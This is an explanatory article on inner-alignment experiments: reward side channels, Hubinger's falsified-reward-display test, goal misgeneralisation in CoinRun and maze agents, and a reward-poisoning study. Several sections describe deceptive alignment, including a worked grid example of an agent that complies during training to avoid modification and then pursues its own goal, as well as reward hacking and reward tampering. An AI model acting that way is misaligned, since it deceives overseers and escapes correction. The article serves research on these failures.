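# Reward side channels in inner-alignment experiments

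## Reward as a training signal and reward as something the agent can read

A reward side channel is a route outside the training process by which a machine-learning system can find out about its reward or affect it. The phrase comes from Evan Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), a list of proposed experiments that grew out of research at OpenAI. Researchers use such channels to study whether a system that learned a task by earning reward now pursues the task, the reward, or something else that happened to accompany both. Good training scores are not enough to answer this question. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error.

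### How reward changes a policy

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to find the door in a maze. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, such as a picture of the maze, and takes an action, such as a step to the left. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, here 1 for reaching the door and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one run through one maze, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems a neural network implements the policy, and the network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. A *training update* changes the parameters so that actions that led to high return become more probable.

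For the family of algorithms known as policy gradients the update has a short formula. *Policy Gradients*, a set of notes from Stanford, derives it as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $J$ for the expected return, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability the policy assigned to its action at step $t$, and $R(\tau)$ for the return of the episode. Moving the parameters along the gradient of the log-probability makes that action more likely, and the return sets how far they move.

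Suppose an episode consists of a single fork, and the network gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each. The agent goes left and finds the door, so the return is 1. If the network holds one adjustable score per direction and the step size is 1, the update raises the score for left by 0.5 and lowers the score for right by 0.5. The probability of going left rises to about 0.73. If the return had been 0, the scores would not have changed.

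The return multiplies the update, but it is not an input to the policy. In the sample code in OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of a course on reinforcement learning, the function that picks an action takes only the observation as an argument, and the return is used later as a weight in the loss function. Switching off the reward after training therefore leaves the agent's behavior in every maze unchanged. Introductory accounts can obscure this. OpenAI's *Part 1*, from the same course, describes an agent that perceives a reward signal, and also remarks that people often use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably. In the basic set-up, the learning algorithm receives the reward, and the network that chooses the actions does not need it as an input.

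### Inner alignment

So reward selects among possible networks without specifying what the selected network will aim at. Hubinger and colleagues introduced terms for describing this. They define an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches over parameters. They call it the *base optimiser* and its criterion, usually expected return, the *base objective*. Sometimes the trained network also runs its own search. It is then a *mesa-optimiser* (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion in its search is the *mesa-objective*. No programmer writes the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training.

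Hubinger and colleagues define *inner alignment* strictly, as the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. *Outer alignment* concerns the gap between the base objective and what the programmers wanted. Experiments usually use a looser notion of inner alignment, the match between the goal a trained system pursues and the objective that trained it, because experimenters can see what a system does but can seldom tell whether it is running a search internally. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal an observer would infer from behaviour the *behavioural objective*, and they warn that even a bottle cap has a trivial one.

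In one toy maze, every training door is red, so a policy that tries to reach doors and one that tries to reach red things earn the same reward. They behave differently only in a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. In a second, less obvious case, a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and reward depends on the lamp. A policy that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight behave identically. Reward arrives only after the delay, which is a clue that it depends on the lamp, but a policy can score perfectly without using that clue.

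### Goal misgeneralisation and its neighbours

An agent that walks skilfully past a blue door to a red chair exhibits *goal misgeneralisation* if it is competently pursuing, in a new situation, a goal that fitted the training reward but was not the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) formalised the idea and demonstrated it in agents including one that ran past the coin it was supposed to collect in a game. The paper's definition requires the policy's return in the new environment to be low. It also requires the policy's trajectories to be more probable, on average, under a mixture of agents that pursue some reward function than under a mixture of unoptimised "devices" that only map inputs to outputs, or $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

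*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) widened the definition to cover any learning system. It also added the requirement that the model still be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning or prompting would bring out the intended behaviour. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

Their main example shows the difference between a wrong goal and a loss of capability in the same agent. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world and must visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at the start. During training, a partner bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its capability, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they swapped in a bot that visits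 the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it fluently around the obstacles and accumulated negative reward. The agent's skill made this outcome worse, since standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world changes and a learned estimate of reward. Improving the world model would normally correct the agent's incompetence, but if the reward estimate is biased, the improvement can do harm because the agent plans more effectively towards the wrong thing.

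A *misspecified reward* is a different fault, one in the reward function itself. Ngo and colleagues call a reward function misspecified to the extent that it fails to match its designer's actual preferences, and they use *reward hacking* for a policy gaining high reward by exploiting the mismatch. They recount a 2017 case in which human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be grasping it. The score is a rough way to tell the two faults apart, since it is high when a policy hacks a faulty reward and low when an agent misgeneralises despite a correct one. If the programmers in the maze example had rewarded touching anything red, the agent would have received full reward for walking to the red chair.

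The categories overlap in practice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can learn from an imperfect reward and also generalise badly from it. It also treats *reward tampering*, in which a system changes the process that produces its reward, as a kind of goal misgeneralisation.

### Three ways to hold a goal

Suppose training has gone well and the agent finds doors of every colour. Hubinger and colleagues describe three arrangements inside the network that would produce this behaviour.

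The goal may be *internalised*, meaning that the parameters specify "reach doors" and no new information about the reward would change that. The system may instead hold its goal *by reference*. It builds a model of the objective from what it observes, and its parameters specify only that it should pursue whatever that model contains. Hubinger and colleagues call this corrigible (correctable) alignment, because changing what the goal refers to changes the goal. In the *deceptive* case, the system models the objective just as well but has a different goal. It serves the objective only as a means to that goal, because failure in training would lead to changes in its parameters.

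A small grid example illustrates the deceptive case. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Only the first two episodes are followed by updates. If the agent goes to B during training, the update turns it into an agent that goes to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it can go to B in the remaining three. The example works only if the agent's objective extends across updates, the agent can model the fact that training selects for A, and it expects the threat of modification to end.

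An internalised goal differs from the other two in how information about the objective reaches the system. Training updates build an internalised goal into the parameters, while in the other two cases the system infers the objective from its input as it runs. In an analysis they call speculative, Hubinger and colleagues give reasons why training might favour either route. Looking up the objective takes computation on every run, which favours internalising it. But a system that can read the objective off its surroundings need not store all of it, so a training process that favours compact solutions may lead to the two modelling cases. A few months later, Hubinger suggested gathering evidence by showing an agent its reward and then falsifying the value shown. Such a test can identify an internalised goal, but it is much weaker at separating a goal by reference from the deceptive case, since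 a deceptive system also behaves corrigibly for as long as that serves its purpose.

### High reward without any representation of reward

All three arrangements concern the objective, which in the maze means doors. Whether the trained agent pursues the reward number is a separate question. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued that by default it will not, a thesis known by the slogan "reward is not the optimization target". The argument starts from how updates work. An update strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action. Early in training, the maze network contains features that respond to walls, openings and patches of red, and updates tie those features to movement. If the network has no representation of reward, then none contributed to the action, and the update cannot strengthen one.

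Training selects for high return, but Turner argues that this selection cannot specifically favour agents that seek reward. If reward arrives exactly when the agent reaches a door, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching doors, and for reaching red things if every door is red. A policy can therefore earn the maximum return without representing reward at all. Turner reserves the term "reward optimiser" for an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward, and the agent never faces that choice in the maze training.

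*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* endorses a narrower form of the thesis, that running a policy trained with current methods does not *necessarily* give a system that acts to maximise the reward function. This seems hard to dispute. The stronger prediction, that trained agents will not come to value reward above all, is easier to challenge. Turner limited the original argument to policy-gradient algorithms that do no planning with a model of the world. An objection in *when is reward ever the optimization target* is that the argument fails even there, because training across many varied tasks can produce a policy that contains its own learning algorithm, which is known as meta-learning. If such a policy has to learn in each episode which actions are rewarded, information about reward is clearly useful to it. Language models raise another difficulty, since they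 have already absorbed a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and updates can strengthen a concept that is already present. Turner has since conceded this point, but maintains that the main thesis stands. The argument is strongest for small agents that learn one task from scratch and cannot observe reward.

The dispute arises partly because the term "RL agent" is ambiguous. In the discussion beneath *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, one reader pointed out that it can mean either a policy produced by reinforcement learning or an agent that maximises expected reward by construction, such as the theoretical model AIXI, which takes reward as an input. The reader proposed calling the first an "RL-trained agent" and the second a "reward-maximiser", and guessed that an RL-trained agent is less likely to become a reward-maximiser if it lacks direct access to its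 rewards during training. Hubinger agreed that the two kinds of agent differ.

### Channels of information and channels of influence

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, describes the standard theory of reinforcement learning using three signals: the agent's actions, the states on which it bases them, and the rewards that define its goal. The agent may know a good deal about how its rewards are computed, but it may not change that computation at will, because the computation defines the task. The chapter also assumes that each episode begins independently of how the previous one ended.

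A *reward side channel* is a path other than the training update by which a system can read information about its reward, or influence its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Walking to the door also affects the reward, but it is not a side channel, because the designers intended the agent to affect the reward that way.

A channel of information adds something to the policy's input. Instead of training $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the ordinary observation, the experimenter trains $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \tilde r_t)$, where $\tilde r_t$ is the *observed reward*. In training it normally matches the *true reward* that drives the updates, but in a test the experimenter can make it differ. Shah and colleagues' agent, which had to visit coloured spheres, had such a channel because its observations included its past reward. It kept following a bad guide even though it observed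 a negative reward after each wrong sphere. Having a channel therefore does not guarantee that a policy will use it, and this agent had little reason to learn to, because its guide in training was always right. Channels of information can also arise unplanned. A language model may learn from its prompt or its training text what its grader, the process that scores its output, rewards. Conditioning behaviour on such beliefs is called *reward-seeking*.

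Through a channel of influence, the agent's actions affect its reward. In Hubinger's example, the agent can do something now that raises its reward in the next episode. In the maze, this might be a lever that takes a few extra steps to reach and moves the next maze's door closer to the start. The lever violates the textbook assumption that episodes are independent, while reward tampering violates the other assumption, that the agent can't affect how its reward is computed.

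An agent that uses a side channel may still have learned the intended goal. Suppose the display in the maze starts showing reward for reaching windows, and the agent heads for them. This is misgeneralisation if the designers wanted an agent that finds doors, but correct generalisation if they wanted one that takes its current task from the display. In the same way, the agent among the spheres would have generalised correctly by abandoning its guide when the numbers turned negative. The experimenter has to decide which goal was intended before treating the behaviour as evidence of correct generalisation or misgeneralisation.

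## The 2019 proposal: show the agent its reward, then falsify it

Evan Hubinger proposed the test in a single paragraph in September 2019, as the first of five experiments in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. He called the list mostly a "brain dump", expected each idea to need a lot more work, and told readers they didn't need permission to take one on. Other entries concern actions that raise reward in the next episode, and environments in which several goals fit the reward equally well.

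The experiment tests how far trained agents internalise their goals and how far they hold them by reference. A few months earlier, Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a capable system might infer its objective from its inputs before training had reshaped its goal, because a gradient update changes the system only slightly in response to any one mistake. They also said that programmers might want to limit a system's access to such information, though they were unsure how far this was possible. In the 2019 experiment, researchers instead deliberately give the agent this information.

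Hubinger expected the answer to help with two problems: how to train corrigible agents and how to avoid deceptive ones.

### The protocol

The experiment has three steps:

1. Train an agent by reinforcement learning, adding the reward from its previous step to each observation.
2. At test time, change the reward that the agent observes.
3. Measure how far the agent continues to optimise the original reward and how far it switches to the new observed one.

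In training, the reward shown to the agent is its true reward from the previous step, so $\tilde r_t = r_{t-1}$. At test time the researchers break this equality. They normally also freeze the parameters, in which case any new behaviour must come from the policy's response to what it sees. The agent cannot control the displayed reward, so the experiment does not involve reward tampering. When a commenter suggested a testbed suited to tampering research, Hubinger replied that most of the listed experiments did not need one.

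The agent needs a memory. Hubinger suggested an LSTM, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, or a transformer, which can look back over earlier inputs. He said this would let the agent keep track of its return over many steps, but even a single reward is hard to use without memory. If the agent's input shows two doors and the number 0, the 0 is no help unless the agent has a record of which door it just opened.

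An agent might therefore ignore the display because its memory works badly. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) studied agents with this kind of memory, which other researchers had often found to perform poorly. With careful tuning, the agents did at least as well as specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments. But in two simple tasks, agents failed to learn when the part that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward shared one memory network. If an agent ignores the display, researchers should check that the same network can use a reward display when a task requires it before they take this as a sign of an internalised goal.

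The agent also has to see its reward early enough to act on it, which is impossible if a game gives reward only when it ends. Joining several games into one long episode would solve this, because the agent would see the reward from one game while playing the next.

Hubinger wanted to compare the main agent with two others. One never sees its reward, so its choices cannot depend on a false display. Suppose this no-reward agent earns 20 at test and the agent with the falsified display earns 14. The difference of 6 roughly measures the effect of the false display. Blanking the display only at test would be a different experiment, because the missing number would be new to an agent trained with the display.

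Before each choice, the other comparison agent sees the *next* step's reward for every available action. This version requires a simulator that can calculate those rewards in advance and, as Hubinger specified, a limited set of actions.

### Predictions and a worked example

Hubinger's predictions appear in a reply to a commenter who was not sure what the distinction between internal goals and goals by reference meant. The commenter wrote that goals are always represented inside the agent and also refer to things in its environment, and therefore asked where the tension was.

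Hubinger answered by returning to internalisation and the two modelling cases, corrigible and deceptive. Hubinger admitted that the distinction is hard to formalise in a way that can be tested now, and offered the side-channel experiment as an attempt to do so.

This is a reasonable answer if the distinction concerns what a goal depends on. An agent that pursues red doors and an agent that pursues a displayed number both have parameters that concern the outside world, but they respond differently when someone changes the display. The commenter's doubt is still partly justified, because the red-door agent also depends on its surroundings, and repainting the doors would change its behavior. The experiment tests whether an agent's goal depends on the displayed reward, not whether the goal is inside or outside the agent.

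Hubinger predicted that a purely internalising agent would either succeed at the old reward but not the new one, or do badly at both. A purely modelling agent would fail at the old reward and succeed at the new one. Hubinger found the modelling result more interesting and wanted to know what circumstances would produce it.

Suppose an agent chooses between a red door and a green door 20 times in a row. Throughout training, opening the red door gives a reward of 1 and opening the green door gives 0. At test the true rewards stay the same, but the researchers swap the displayed rewards, so the agent sees 0 after opening the red door and 1 after opening the green one.

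An agent with an internalised preference for red opens the red door 20 times. Its true return is 20 and its observed return is 0. An agent that follows the display opens the red door once, sees a 0, tries the green door, sees a 1 and stays with green. It has a true return of 1 and an observed return of 19. An agent that chooses at random averages 10 on both returns.

Hubinger did not specify a formula for measuring the switch. A simple *switching score* is the observed return as a share of both returns together:

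$$S = \frac{\tilde G}{G + \tilde G}$$

Here $G$ is the true return and $\tilde G$ is the observed return, and neither can be negative. The score is 0 for the internalising agent, 0.95 for the agent that follows the display, and 0.5 on average for an agent that chooses at random.

With two doors and an exact reversal, the returns always add up to 20, so either return determines the other and the score loses no information. This changes as soon as the agent has something else to do. Suppose there is also a blue door that pays 0 and displays 0:

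| Behaviour at test | True return | Observed return | Switching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens red | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Opens red once, then always green | 1 | 19 | 0.95 |
| Chooses between red and green at random (average) | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Opens red ten times, then green ten times | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Opens red twice, green twice and blue 16 times | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Opens green twice and blue 18 times | 0 | 2 | 1 |
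| Always opens blue | 0 | 0 | undefined |

An agent that opens the green door twice and otherwise wastes its time gets a perfect switching score. An agent that mostly opens the blue door gets the same score as one that splits its choices between red and green. Researchers therefore have to report both returns, particularly because Hubinger's prediction for internalisation includes doing badly at both. They should also show the choices trial by trial, because an agent that chooses at random can have the same totals as one that keeps to the red door for ten trials and then switches.

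### Why an agent might never learn to read the display

The main weakness of the design is that the agent may not need the display. If the red door is always the rewarded one in training, the rule "always open red" earns the full 20. So does the rule "start with red, stay with the same door after a 1 and change doors after a 0". Because both rules earn the same reward, training doesn't select for reading the display. The rules produce opposite results at test, so the outcome depends on which one the network happened to learn.

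There is some reason to expect the agent to learn the simpler rule, because it then doesn't have to look up its objective on every run. Hubinger and colleagues noted that such a shortcut helps when its connection to the objective is stable. In the door example the connection never changes, so training can build in a preference for red, and nothing in training favors keeping a check against the display.

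A reversed display is also unfamiliar to the agent. In training, it always saw a 1 after the red door and a 0 after the green door, and at test it sees only the reverse. A draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter, posted under *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, aptly described the test as putting the model in a "confusing situation". A fall in true return may mean that the agent has changed its target, or that the unfamiliar input has disrupted a policy that never used the display as a guide.

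With more doors, the researchers could have the display show a 1 for green in one test, blue in another and yellow in a third. If the agent goes to the door with the 1 each time, it is tracking the display, and disruption alone would be a poor explanation.

A policy with only two parameters shows how arbitrary the outcome can be. Let the probability of opening the red door be

$$P(\text{red}) = \sigma(b + wx), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

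The parameter $b$ is a fixed preference for red and $w$ is the weight on the display. The input $x$ is +1 when the display favours red and −1 when it favours green. (A 1 after the red door favours red, and so does a 0 after the green door.) Since only red pays, the expected reward on each trial equals $P(\text{red})$, and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial b} = \sigma'(b+wx), \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial w} = x\,\sigma'(b+wx)$$

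In training $x$ is always +1, so the two gradients are equal. If both parameters start at 0, they rise together. Once each reaches 2, the agent opens the red door with probability $\sigma(4)$, or about 0.98. When the researchers reverse the display, $x$ becomes −1, the two terms cancel, and the probability drops to 0.5. The agent now averages 10 and 10, the same as an untrained agent, even though it performed almost perfectly in training.

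If the researchers encode the display on a larger scale, with $x$ at +2 in training and −2 at test, the weight $w$ grows twice as fast as $b$. When $b$ is 1 and $w$ is 2, the agent opens the red door with probability 0.99 in training but only about 0.05 at test, so it follows the display. On a smaller scale, with $x$ at +0.5 and then −0.5, $w$ grows half as fast as $b$. When $b$ is 2 and $w$ is 1, the probability is about 0.92 in training and 0.82 at test, so the agent still usually opens the red door. All three cases have the same reward and task, and differ only in the size of the input.

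Real networks are far more complicated than this, and it is harder to predict whether they will rely more on the display or the fixed preference. But larger networks have the same ambiguity, because if the two always agree in training, the reward cannot determine how much the agent should rely on each.

### What the next-step display changes

An agent with the next-step display sees a 1 beside the red door and a 0 beside the green door before it chooses. The rule "open the door with the higher number" earns the full return from the first trial. It needs no memory and works before the agent has learned anything about the doors. In the two-parameter policy, $x$ is now the number beside red minus the number beside green. With the previous-step display, the network first has to learn to combine the last reward with its memory of the door it opened.

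The next-step display is still redundant if the red door always has the reward, because "always open red" does equally well, but it changes how easily training can find a rule that uses the display. If the display is reversed at test, an agent that opens the door with the higher number gets a true return of 0 and an observed return of 20. The agent doesn't need even one trial to discover the change.

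Comparing the two agents helps explain why the previous-step agent might ignore its display. If the next-step agent follows its own false display, the previous-step agent may have kept to red only because its information was harder to use. If neither agent follows its display, that is better evidence for a built-in preference, because the next-step agent could have followed its display with almost no computation.

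Following the next-step display is weaker evidence about an agent's goals, because the agent can choose the largest number shown without any model of an objective. Longer tasks reduce this problem. In a maze that gives reward only at the door, every next-step number is 0 until the agent is beside the door, so the agent has to find its own way until the last move.

### Noise, codes and information at a price

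Hubinger also suggested adding noise to the observed reward, which favours the fixed preference in the two-parameter policy. If the display points to the correct door on only 80% of training trials, the average value of $x$ is 0.6, and $w$ initially grows 60% as fast as $b$. Noise also makes the test easier to interpret, because the agent sometimes sees a 0 after opening the red door in training, so that combination is no longer completely new at test. The experimenter has to weigh this benefit against giving the agent a weaker reason to read the display.

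Another extension replaces the displayed reward with a function of it, such as the output of a randomly initialised neural network. The agent might see 0.7 when the reward is 1 and 1.3 when it is 0, and would have to learn that the lower number is better. For the two doors this probably makes little difference, because an agent trained from scratch has no initial reason to treat 1 as better than 0. With many possible rewards, the mapping from reward to display would be harder to learn, and researchers could test whether agents follow the display only when it is easy to decode.

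*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* also raises the question of what happens if the agent has to work for the information. Suppose looking at the display reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 per trial. An agent that always opens the red door without looking earns 20 in training, while one that looks every time earns 18. Training then selects against looking, and a false display at test has no effect because the agent never sees it. Looking is worthwhile only if the agent cannot get the information elsewhere with a smaller loss of reward.

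If training rewarded red in some episodes and green in others, the display would be necessary. In the two-parameter policy, the updates to $b$ would then tend to cancel out while $w$ kept growing. Hubinger also lists as an open question whether an objective could be so complex that a system with suitable *inductive biases* (leanings towards some solutions over others) would have to work it out from its environment instead of learning it directly. A preference for one colour of door is a much simpler objective than that.

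### The nearest experiments

No known published experiment uses this exact protocol, which combines a fixed training reward, a falsified display at test and both comparison agents. Several experiments contain parts of it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a later, related experiment with language models, uses hints about reward that conflict with direct instructions.

The agent that Shah and colleagues studied, which moved among coloured spheres, illustrates how an observed reward can be redundant, although in this case the reward was always accurate. In training, the agent's partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, and the agent learned to remember the order of the spheres and continue alone. It could do even this without consulting its reward. The agent also tended to follow bad guides, and one proposed remedy was to train it with a wider range of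 partners, which would have given it a reason to check its reward.

An agent can also read its reward without pursuing it. Ni and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot that could observe its positions and joint angles but not its velocity. Adding past rewards to its inputs raised its return from 981.6 to 1345.0. They suggest that the rewards helped the robot infer its speed. If so, falsifying the rewards could make it misjudge its speed and stumble. An experimenter who looked only at the resulting drop in true return might wrongly conclude that the robot had been pursuing the displayed reward.

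The closest match at test time comes from security research. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) trained a transformer on many tasks in which it had to find the best of five options from the rewards it observed. They then froze its parameters, let an attacker falsify the observed reward on 40% of steps, and scored the agent on the true reward. Over 500 steps, its *regret*, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option, was 11.5 with unaltered rewards and 59.4 under an attack designed to mislead this model. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167 on average, so the false rewards substantially harmed the agent's performance, but it still did much better than chance.

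This agent clearly relied on its observed rewards, but it had to, because the best option changed from task to task. It was also trained to predict the best action from examples, so reward never drove its updates. The experiment therefore does not show whether an agent trained by reward on one unchanging task would come to depend on a reward display it does not need.

Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained a version of the agent against attackers, and its regret under the same attack was only 24.8. That agent still had to use observed rewards to find the best option in each new task, but false rewards misled it less. Similarly, an agent that resists a reversed display may have learned to distrust the display, so a low switching score does not show that it has internalised its goal.

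## Agents that see no reward: the coin and maze experiments

Hubinger's 2019 list also contained an experiment that does not require showing the agent its reward. Researchers train an agent in an environment where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then test it in one where those objectives call for different behaviour. Hubinger most wanted to find an agent that competently pursued a *proxy*, an objective that matched the true reward in training, and earned little true reward as a result. Hubinger guessed that agents would favour proxies that are easy to optimise and simple to describe in terms of the agent's input.

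Langosco and colleagues produced the first such agents in 2021. They modified games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games that generates new levels automatically, and typically trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The network had no memory and saw only the current picture of the game. Only the training algorithm received the reward. The results are therefore the closest evidence on the comparison agent in Hubinger's side-channel test, which never sees its reward. However, Langosco and colleagues changed the game at test time rather than a reward display.

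### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In testing, Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

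An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the share of coins it collects means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in the same way. It got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a script that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain the gap. Shah and colleagues trained agents from ten random seeds (a seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting parameters) and then made the coin invisible, which hardly changed average scores. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy blind to it would have, so the agent may have been slightly drawn to the coin.

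When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent missed far fewer coins at test, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of every training level, and their agents handled coins placed anywhere. The reward function was the same throughout, but in the more varied levels an agent that always ran right would sometimes miss the coin and lose reward.

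### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues based their first maze experiment on another of Hubinger's ideas. A mouse had to reach a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese appeared in random places during testing, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the goal's position in training helped less here than in CoinRun. The researchers trained other agents with the cheese scattered over a region around the corner, and these agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

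*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) examined one of these networks, trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a five-by-five block at the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner, the network reached the cheese roughly 71% of the time. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The network apparently pursued both the cheese and the corner, and which one it reached depended on the maze.

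Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of the network tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single number in one channel often sent the mouse to the corresponding spot. This is unusually direct evidence that the network had internalised a goal, though it had at least one other.

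In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random location. At test they offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. This is misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines, which it had no way to learn from training.

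In the last game, keys and chests, the proxy is a means to the real goal. The agent collects keys, spends one to open each chest, and earns reward only for chests. Training levels held twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to grab every key. Test levels held twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen.

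Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game where apples earn reward and shields only protect against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. They called it a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training, and goal misgeneralisation if it reached the end of a level but missed a randomly placed coin. An agent that finishes a difficult level has kept its skills, so a loss of capability doesn't explain a low score there.

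They also checked their formal definition, which compares a mixture of goal-seeking agents with a mixture of unoptimised "devices". On a 20-by-20 grid, they wrote four kinds of path, each imitating a different kind of behaviour. In the table, a lower score means the mixture explains the path better.

| Path | Score under agents (−log p) | Score under devices (−log p) | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
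| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The measure correctly identifies the random mover as the one without a goal. But that test used scripted paths on a small grid, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The diagnosis in CoinRun therefore rests on the simpler counts and on watching the agent play.

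### Proxies for reward and reward itself

The agents followed a direction, a corner, a colour or a supply of keys, which had all correlated with reward in training. None of them could see a reward signal, so the results don't show whether they would have followed one. CoinRun is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that trained agents pursue reward.

Adding Hubinger's reward display alone would not settle the question in CoinRun or the mazes, because they give reward only when the episode ends. The keys-and-chests environment is better suited, because an agent with a memory and a display could notice that reward comes from chests and not from keys.

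The nearest thing to a reward signal inside these agents is the *critic*, a part of the network that learns to estimate future reward. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to evaluate actions, but the part of the network that chooses actions does not receive them as input. Langosco and colleagues compared the CoinRun critic's estimates for 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference.

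The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had always been. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The policy was therefore pursuing neither the coin nor the situation its critic rated highest. This fits Turner's account, in which updates strengthen rewarded behaviour without making reward the agent's goal, but the evidence comes from one agent in one game.

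In the essay *What is inner alignment?*, Jan Leike defines inner misalignment for systems that get reward in training but not at test time. Such a system learns to solve new tasks and must have its own version of the reward function, which may differ from the one the designers wanted. Leike called an early version of the yellow-object experiment the best empirical example of the problem he had seen. The experiment fits his definition only loosely, because the definition assumes a memory that lasts from one attempt to the next, which the maze agent lacked.

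### Which proxy an agent learns

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) traced much of the preference for yellow over lines to the way computers encode colour, although it had looked like a general preference for colour. They noticed that when the game's picture was shrunk for the network, lines vanished about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. So they built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects, where they could train over 1,000 agents.

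A yellow object appears in both the red and green channels of an image, and an agent can learn to find it through either one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Given a yellow gem and a red line, most agents preferred the gem. When the researchers made the line green, many of the same agents preferred the line. An agent that had learned to look for green would see both objects in the green channel and could choose between them by shape. In another test, on black backgrounds, agents' choices between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line.

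Differences in random seed also produced rare exceptions. Among 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Langosco and colleagues saw consistent behaviour over multiple seeds, but an exception this rare would probably not appear in a handful of runs.

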